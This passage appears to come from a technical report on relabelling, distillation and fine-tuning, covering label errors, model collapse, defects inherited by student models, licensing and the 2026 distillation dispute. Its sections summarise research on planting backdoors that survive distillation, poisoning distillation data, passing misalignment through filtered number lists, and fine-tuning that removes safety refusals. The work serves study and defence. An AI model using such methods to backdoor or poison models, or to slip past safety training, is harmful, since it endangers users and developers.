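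Some researchers want to avoid human labels altogether. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction based on at least three imperfect labels for each item. Such a method has to assume something about how the labels' errors are related, and that assumption is worth checking because of the large overlaps between language models.

None of these methods repairs individual labels. The company can correct its figure from 14% to 5%, but 19,000 ordinary messages in the archive are still labelled "complaint", and a student model trained on them will learn from the wrong labels. A clerk who reads the disagreements in the sample can look for patterns, such as sarcasm, and the company can then rewrite its instructions to the labeller or relabel those messages.

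### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Errors can also build up if each new model labels the data for the next one. Suppose each model learns the complaint share in its training labels but mislabels a tenth of complaints and a tenth of non-complaints. If the true share is 5%, the first model labels 14% of items as complaints, the second 21% and the third 27%, and the share keeps rising towards 50%.

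If half of each training batch instead comes from the clerks' original labels, the same calculation gives 14%, 18% and 19%, levelling off at 20%. Keeping the original labels limits the rise, but the figure still ends up four times too high. Real models would not repeat their errors so regularly, and a student that copied its teacher exactly would stay at 14%.

In a more extreme case, models write the training data themselves. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models got worse at predicting real text. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the output barely resembled the original text. The researchers call this decline model collapse. It was small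 when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally add new data to the old instead of replacing it. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round level if the datasets accumulate. In round $k$ the newest dataset is only $1/k$ of the total, so its random error adds about $1/k^2$ to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. They saw the same contrast between replacing and accumulating data in experiments with language and image models.

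The dispute is now partly about what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in use, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data still reduces it, and argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even 1% of synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. In the complaint example with the clerks' labels kept, the error is limited, but adding more data never eliminates it.

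The bound of 1.64 also applies to random errors, which partly cancel between rounds, but a mistake that every round repeats in the same direction does not cancel. Relabelling is safer than model collapse in one respect, because the messages remain real and unusual ones can't disappear. Their labels can still be wrong, so the company should keep the clerks' labels in every round and never let a model overwrite them.

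### Test sets labelled by the same model

A test set with labels from the same model hides all these errors. A student that copies the labeller perfectly scores 100% on such a test, although it sorts only 90% of the messages correctly. A model that sorted every message correctly would score 90%, because its answers would differ from the test labels wherever the labeller was wrong. Going by these scores, the company would choose the student, even though it is less accurate.

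The same test would also mislead the company during training. With self-training, the score could rise each round as the network assigned higher probabilities to its wrong answers. Labelling the test set with a different language model would only partly fix this, because the second model is likely to share many of the first model's errors.

People also mislabel data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test sets that found wrong labels in at least 3.3% of cases on average. But human errors have less in common with the student model's errors, so scoring the student against human labels is less likely to give it credit for copying its teacher's mistakes.

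The company can still use machine labels to enlarge its test, as long as it corrects the score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this problem. Suppose the student agrees with the labeller on 97% of 20,000 new messages. On a random 500 that clerks have also labelled, it agrees with the labeller on 96% but with the clerks on 89%. The machine-labelled test therefore overstates the student's accuracy by 7 points, and the corrected figure is 90%.

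## Which defects pass from the old model to the new one

Reviewers can find labelling errors by reading the labels, but some defects can't be found this way. A pre-trained model may contain a backdoor, a prejudice learned from its training text or a stranger's address, and still do well on every test the company runs.

Fine-tuning and distillation have nearly opposite effects on such defects. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the downloaded model, so that it files any message containing a certain odd phrase under "delivery". Real customers never write the phrase, so fine-tuning on their messages creates no pressure to change the weights behind the backdoor, which therefore tends to survive. A student with its own starting weights is trained only on the model's outputs for ordinary messages. The backdoor doesn't affect those outputs, so the student doesn't learn it.

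### Defects in the weights

An adversarial weakness resembles a backdoor, but nobody planted it. A small change to the input, such as a misspelling that a reader would hardly notice, makes the model give a wrong answer. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that fine-tuned models inherit both kinds of defect, and proposed a partial remedy. They ran the old model on the new task's data, kept the weights that the task used, and retrained the rest from scratch. This reduced inherited defects by 63% to 86% in image tasks and by 40% to 61% in language tasks, but lowered accuracy by about 3%. The company would find this method harder to apply today, because 1,300 messages are too few to retrain much of a model with 8 billion weights. LoRA often leaves backdoors in place.

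*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The study covered ten chains in which someone had fine-tuned one published model to make another. Of the altered texts that fooled the earlier model, 71.3% also fooled the later one. Fine-tuning usually made BERT models easier to fool, raising the attacks' success rate by 12.6% on average. Models of a related design, ELECTRA, became harder to fool.

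An attacker who guesses which public model the company started from could therefore prepare misleading messages without access to the company's sorter. However, altered texts often fool unrelated models too, so some of the 71.3% may not be due to inheritance.

### Backdoors in distillation

Because students are rarely trained on examples that activate a teacher's backdoor, engineers have come to regard distillation on clean data as a way to remove one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show when this works and when it fails in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. They planted backdoors in ImageNet classifiers and distilled each classifier into a smaller network using unaltered photographs. The table shows how often the backdoor produced the attacker's chosen answer in two teacher-student pairs.

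| Kind of backdoor | Success in the teachers | Success in the students |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard kinds with artificial triggers | 96.4–99.98% | 0.1–1.0% |
| Tied to a natural pattern in one corner of the picture | 99.9–99.95% | 94.8–96.2% |
| Tied to a natural pattern across the whole picture | 100% | 96.7–99.0% |

The last two kinds survive because their triggers already occur in clean photographs. If the odd phrase in the company's example were a common way of signing off, used in 3% of messages, about 6,000 messages in the archive would contain it. The teacher would mark them all as "delivery", and the student would learn the rule from messages that nobody had tampered with. Lee and colleagues' students learned such a rule even though their training loss was partly based on the true labels.

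The backdoor's success rate also depended on which photographs the student trained on. It remained at 100% with photographs from a different collection, COCO. With a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it was at least 94.7% if the attacker's chosen class was among the 50, and zero if it was not. Leaving out the attacker's class is a weak defence for a company that needs its student to recognise every kind of message and does not know which kind the attacker chose.

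These backdoors lowered the teachers' accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points, but a company that downloads a model has no clean copy to compare it with.

Soft labels can also carry a backdoor in small changes to the probabilities. *BackWeak* trains the teacher so that its outputs on harmless inputs shift slightly, and the student copies the shifts. According to *BackWeak* (2025), neural attention distillation removes this backdoor if engineers apply it to the teacher before the student learns from it. This method fine-tunes a copy of the teacher on a little clean data, then trains the teacher to match the copy's internal signals. Hard labels would probably lose most of these shifts, but they would not stop a backdoor tied to a common pattern, because that kind of backdoor makes the top answer itself wrong.

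A student can also learn a backdoor that its teacher does not have. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) showed this by adding manipulated images to the distillation data, choosing ones that a clean teacher already misclassified in the way the attacker wanted. Anyone can write to the company's support address, so its archive of messages deserves as much suspicion as a downloaded model.

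### Social bias

Common inputs trigger a bias, so it is more like the backdoors that survive distillation. If the downloaded model tends to treat messages in imperfect English as complaints, this bias will affect its outputs throughout the archive, because many customers write such messages.

Fine-tuning on balanced data, in which imperfect English is no more common among complaints than among other messages, may not remove the old model's bias. In *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues found that a bias could persist even after they had removed it from the new data. They studied both biases they had planted and biases that models acquire from standard datasets such as ImageNet.

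A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Let $x_1$ measure how angry a message is and $x_2$ how imperfect its English is. The two vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the right answer is $x_1$. The old model's only feature is $x_1 + x_2$. If this feature is frozen, the company can train only an output weight $w$, and the average squared error is

$$(w-1)^2 + w^2$$

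This is lowest at $w = 0.5$. The new model's answer is then $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, so imperfect English counts as much as anger, even though the training data is perfectly balanced. Full fine-tuning could reduce the weight on $x_2$ to zero, but only if the English in the training messages varies.

The best evidence on distillation comes from fair teachers. In the test on toxic posts described earlier, distillation made students behave more like a teacher that treated racial groups more equally. It would presumably also make students behave more like a biased teacher.

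Hard labels can also be biased, like the machine labels that reversed the difference between the parties in legislators' tweets. A student trained on those labels would probably learn the reversed difference. A bias can matter even if it doesn't change the student's top answers. If a labeller wrongly marks a random 20% of harmless messages in imperfect English as complaints, the student may still classify these messages correctly but give each a 20% probability of being a complaint. A company that sends a supervisor every message with a probability above 15% would then send all of these harmless messages.

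The company could test for this by having someone rewrite 200 messages in both fluent and imperfect English, then counting how often the old model's answer changes between the two versions and how often the new model's does.

### Private and memorised data

A fine-tuned model starts with whatever the old model memorised, including any names and addresses. Fine-tuning may make the model less likely to output them, but the weights may still hold them.

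In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that distillation alone gave only limited protection against membership inference attacks, which test whether a particular record was in the training data. The student never sees the teacher's training data, but an attack could succeed even if nobody had queried the teacher about the record, because a record also affects the teacher's answers to similar inputs. If the teacher trained on one customer's unusual complaint about a broken kettle, its probabilities for other kettle messages may shift slightly, and the student copies the shift.

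The attacks worked best when the teacher's data resembled the student's, or when the attacker could add examples to the teacher's data. The first condition applies to the company, since both models train on its customers' messages.

A student may learn what the teacher memorised about examples missing from the student's own data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) cites work by Behrens and Zdeborová that demonstrated this. A student with enough soft labels to reproduce the teacher's behaviour closely also reproduces the teacher's answers on those examples.

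How much information can leak through hard labels depends on what the labels are. A student trained on written replies may learn to repeat an address that appears in one of them, whereas a label that only assigns a message to one of ten kinds can't contain an address.

PATE is a form of relabelling designed to protect private data. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. The owner splits the private records into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. The teachers then vote on the label of a public, unlabelled example. The program adds random noise to each count and releases only the winner:

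$$\hat y = \operatorname{argmax}_k\,(n_k + \text{noise}_k)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of votes for kind $k$. The student trains on these labels without access to the private records or the true counts.

Each record goes to only one teacher, so changing it can move at most one vote. Suppose 250 teachers cast 190 votes for billing, 40 for login trouble and 20 for other kinds. If the noise added to each count follows a Laplace distribution with an average size of 20, moving one vote changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. The same noise would put login trouble ahead of billing only about once in 800 tries.

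Each additional label reveals a little more, so the owner has to limit how many labels the teachers give. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers to label 100 images of handwritten digits for a student that also learned from unlabelled images. The student reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% without privacy protection. The privacy guarantee for all 100 labels together was a factor of about 7.7, apart from a very small probability of failure.

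The company has too few messages for PATE. Splitting 1,300 messages among 250 teachers would leave each with about five. With ten teachers and a vote of eight to two, the same noise would put the losing kind ahead of the winning one 43% of the time. PATE also treats the unlabelled examples as public, but the company's archive is private. The method suits an owner, such as a group of hospitals, that has a very large private dataset and a separate public one.

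### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some traits pass through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

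More harmful traits passed in the same way. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of comparison students. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and the researchers kept only the correct and harmless ones, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for comparison students.

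A network with two weights shows how training on numbers could pass a preference for owls from teacher to student. Its score for a certain number is $w_1 + w_2$, its score for "owl" is $w_1$, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $w_1$ to 1, which also raises its score for the number to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's score for the number. This raises both of its weights equally to 0.5, so its score for "owl" rises to 0.5.

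Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance $\delta$ from the shared starting weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's training data respond to each weight. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is about $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. Its overlap with the teacher's move is

$$\eta\,\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2$$

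which can't be negative, whatever the training data is. The argument needs a shared starting point. In another network, where the score for "owl" is $w_1 - w_2$, raising both weights to 0.5 would leave that score at 0.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains what the student learns in terms of activations, the signals inside the network. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction, and training on that model's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly picked up the trait. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the trait disappeared. The explanation also predicts which traits will pass. For four of the 16 animals, adding the corresponding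 direction to an untrained model had no effect, and students trained on numbers did not pick up those four preferences either.

A single direction does not seem to explain everything that passes from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated everyday instructions. A student trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single direction they found reached 48.8%. It failed completely on counts higher than those in the teacher's training, while the student still got 11.1% of these right.

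Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor that made the teacher answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 lists of numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for others. With hard labels, the rate peaked at 17.0%, which took 4.5 million lists. Distillation on data without the trigger is therefore a less reliable way to remove backdoors when the teacher and student share a base model.

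Testing the student only for the teacher's exact trait can miss a related trait it has picked up. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher told to like emerald raised the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one matching the teacher's trait.

### Is LoRA responsible?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile. In their experiments, a preference for cats passed most strongly at a LoRA rank of 8 and one for eagles at 64. The effect weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. A student that learned to prefer wolves named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but only 12.9% with an empty one.

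Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in November with a separate rate for each rank, and the trait instead passed on most strongly at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect.

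LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, though it makes the effect appear with much less data. Feng and colleagues suspect that a simple preference is the easiest way for a restricted student to fit the teacher's numbers, while an unrestricted one can memorise individual lists. Their main results use the learning rate that gave the strongest trait in each case, so they show how strong the effect can be rather than its usual strength. Given Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts, a company should still test a student with the system prompt used in training as well as with others.

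### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer of animal preferences between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. Blank and colleagues found that the direction for a trait in an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a letter-counting skill did not pass from a Qwen model to a Nemotron one.

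Tang, Anand and Paulo have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that transfer between different models is possible. They trained many small students on lists of numbers and compared each with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and how much it typically rose in those cases.

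| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect between different models is real but usually small. Exceptions include one student of a different model that gained 61 points. The last column leaves out the students that showed no clear effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

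Soft labels passed on preferences more consistently. In on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But this signal is less hidden than the one in the numbers, because the teacher gives the word "bear" a probability even when the word is not in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two sizes of Pythia.

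Traits also pass between models through ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which filtered answers to everyday instructions passed on a preference, although later work found subtle traces of that preference in the answers.

A model can pass on a trait even when it is used only to filter the training data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started from 740,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They used a small OLMo model to select the 25,000 pairs that best fitted a hidden instruction, such as to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made unrelated Llama and Qwen models more inclined to flatter.

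Hu and colleagues also developed a program that looks for such traits by searching for an instruction that would make the original model likely to produce the dataset. On lists of numbers from teachers that preferred particular animals, 18 of the 20 instructions it found named the right animal. It also found the trait in data from Llama models whose students had barely changed. When the researchers trained those students differently, the trait appeared, so one harmless student does not prove that a dataset is safe for others. They tested the program only on datasets built to contain a trait.

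The company's small sorter is at little risk of inheriting these defects, because its design differs from its teacher's and it can only output one of ten message types. The reply-drafting assistant is at more risk, especially if the company trains it on text from a tuned version of the same base model.

### How far each defect travels

In the table, "no good evidence" means that none of the studies above settles the question. "Probably" means that the entry is based on how the method works or on a closely related experiment.

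| Defect | Further training of the weights | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an artificial trigger | Often survives, especially with LoRA | Usually lost on clean data; can partly pass within one base model | Can partly pass within one base model, given millions of examples; otherwise no good evidence |
| Backdoor tied to a common pattern | No good evidence | Passes almost intact if the data includes the attacker's chosen class | Probably passes |
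| Adversarial weakness | Often survives | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Social bias | Can survive balanced data | Probably passes | Probably passes if the labels are biased |
| Memorised private data | Present at the start; no good evidence on how much remains | Partly passes | Written replies can repeat it; PATE limits what labels reveal |
| Trait hidden in unrelated data | Present at the start; no good evidence on how long it lasts | Passes within one base model and between some different ones | Often passes within one base model; usually weak between different ones |

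## Permission, provenance and the law

Besides licences and terms of service, the company has to consider regulators' rules, some of which depend on how much computation went into training. It has to check all of these before it builds its sorter, because changing how it trains the model later won't give it a permission it lacks.

### Weights, outputs and labelled data

A fine-tuned model is a modified copy of someone else's weights. A company needs permission to make that copy, and further permission to give it to a partner firm. It could instead share only its LoRA update, which contains none of the original weights, but the partner would then have to get the original model under that model's licence.

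Distillation copies no weights, so the main question is whether the company may train a model on the teacher's outputs. Relabelling raises the same question. If the company wants to publish its labelled archive, it also needs the right to publish the messages, which customers wrote and which may contain their names and addresses.

Open-weight licences vary widely. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone modify, share and sell the model if they keep the legal notices and say which files they changed. DeepSeek released R1 under the shorter MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil it. Meta's own licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, but developers who distribute the new model must give it a name that begins with "Llama".

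Owners of closed models withhold the weights and restrict use of the outputs by contract. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without its permission. The Decoder reports that most providers have similar terms.

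A sorter for the company's own messages hardly competes with ChatGPT. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 included an exception for classifiers trained on its outputs, as long as customers didn't distribute or sell those classifiers. The reply-drafting assistant is a harder case, because it does something that businesses also buy from OpenAI. Terms change, so the company should keep a copy of the version in force when it collects the outputs.

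A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads a dataset that another firm labelled with a closed model may never have accepted the model owner's terms. Whether that person may train on the labels depends on the dataset's own licence and on copyright questions that courts have not settled.

### Missing records

A company can check these permissions only if it knows where a model came from. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 engineers who used Hugging Face. Ten complained of missing details, including datasets and licences, and nine said models often performed differently from what their publishers claimed. The researchers approached the users who had contributed the most models, so less experienced users probably have at least as much trouble. None of the 12 described using a model for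 distillation or labelling, so the interviews are mainly evidence about fine-tuning.

Jiang and colleagues also examined 63,182 models on Hugging Face in August 2022. The site had verified the identity of only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%), which makes it easier for an attacker to pose as a well-known laboratory. Only 132 of the models' repositories (0.2%) had changes that contributors had signed cryptographically so that users could check who made them. The ninth most downloaded model had 6.9 million downloads a month and no documentation page.

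Those figures are four years old and may have improved, but there are now more models to trace. By the end of 2024, the site listed more than a million models, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Signatures and verified names would solve only part of the problem, because they identify the uploader but not the data or earlier model used to make the upload.

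If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads the result under an MIT licence, they can't grant rights that Meta withheld. A company that wants to use the model therefore has to trace it back to the original weights and read each licence along the way. It should also keep its own records, including a checksum of every weight file and, for each machine-made label, the date and the model and instructions that produced it. If a backdoor or licensing problem comes to light later, the company can use these records to find which models need replacing.

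### Detecting reuse afterwards

Fine-tuning is the easiest kind of reuse to detect for someone who has both weight files. If a rank-8 LoRA update was merged into a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the 16.8 million differences between the original and the copy all follow from the 65,536 numbers in $A$ and $B$. Two separately trained matrices would almost never differ so simply. Full fine-tuning doesn't leave this pattern, but it usually changes the weights so little that the two files still match closely. The comparison has to allow for reordering, since someone can rearrange the units in a layer without changing the model's answers. If the suspected copy runs on someone else's servers, outsiders can't make the comparison.

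A distilled student has its own weights, so anyone trying to identify its teacher can examine only its behaviour. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, because good models tend to agree. In the experiments by Stanton and colleagues described earlier, students of a different teacher often agreed with a group of networks nearly as much as the group's own students did. A model that outputs "I am ChatGPT" may have been distilled from ChatGPT, or may have learned the phrase from web pages.

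Owners of teacher models rely on their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that the company linked distillation campaigns to particular laboratories through its access data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Such records can show who collected a model's outputs, but not what the collector did with them.

Developers sometimes publish what they did. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found researchers describing how they used American models. In a paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

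Relabelling is usually the hardest to detect, because the label "billing" looks the same whether a clerk or a model chose it. Longer labels can contain clues, such as the phrases that Whisper tends to add to transcripts where the audio is silent.

### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting their models' outputs in coordinated campaigns (Lawfare, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges with its models between 22 April and 5 June. In July, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its K3 model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

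The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI joined in that September with an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in breach of the American companies' terms. They call this the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

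Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August of that year. This error doesn't refute the main accusation.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless on 9 September. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

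On 30 September, OpenAI published its own case, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It describes an attempt to extract the models' reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users, and dates the first activity to early July. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that the company counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but, as Johnson points out, gave no technical evidence for this link.

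The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Both accept that distillation is a standard technique, and AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal. The American complaint is about permission. DeepSeek's licence allows American companies to distil R1, so the ministry's comparison holds only for models whose owners forbid distillation. US officials have also argued that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. In talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no firm commitment.

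People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation on the scale of the 28.8 million reported exchanges could account for much of a model's skill at reasoning or programming, but the developer would still have to build a strong model to train. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion, or 0.4% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta pre-trained Llama 3 8B. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but the number of exchanges is 72 times the 400,000 prompts that Thinking Machines used to teach a small Qwen3 model competition mathematics.

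The dispute could also affect ordinary customers. The agencies advise American AI companies to watch for unusually heavy use and to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A company that opens a new account and sends 200,000 messages for labelling in one night might look like a distiller. If the provider then altered its answers, the company would get worse labels without warning. This is another reason to have clerks check a random sample.

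### Rules based on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both thresholds use the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability, which becomes less reliable when developers reuse pre-trained models.

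Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. A teacher with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, well above the EU threshold. Suppose it writes a trillion tokens of training text for a student with 8 billion weights:

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | $8.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
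| Student trains on it | $0.5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Total | $8.5 \times 10^{23}$ |

The total is less than a tenth of the threshold, even including the computing the teacher used to write training text. Under the Act's Recital 111, computing for synthetic data and fine-tuning counts, but the recital does not mention the computing that trained the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address model reuse. That is slightly too strong, since a teacher that writes training text is generating synthetic data, but the largest share of the computing, which trained the teacher, does seem to be left out.

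They propose that regulators either cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to $10^{24}$ in the EU. The first rule would cover the student in the example, but the second would not, because the student falls just below the lower threshold. The first rule is also meant to cover developers who train a large teacher, never release it and sell only its students, although regulators would have to know that the teacher exists. But taken literally, the first rule would cover even a very weak student.

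The tenfold figure is only a rough guide. It is partly based on cases in which the student was about ten times smaller than its teacher, and a smaller student may not be as capable. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, or 2.5 times less. Another case they cite used 50 times less.

For fine-tuning, they suggest adding its computing to the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training. They wanted to find the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model. They estimate that the loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a drop of 2%. With a published scaling law in which loss falls as computing to the power 0.15, the required increase is

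$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

or 14.4%, which they round up. The rule would spare most developers, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a similar comparison to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The company is far below either limit. If its 1,300 messages average 200 tokens and it trains on them twice, it processes 520,000 tokens. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about one part in 29 million.

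But a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. As described earlier, 100 harmless examples were enough to make a Llama 3 model comply with most harmful requests. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the computing used in the original training. Any threshold that exempts ordinary fine-tuning would miss changes like these, so regulators would have to test the modified models to find them.
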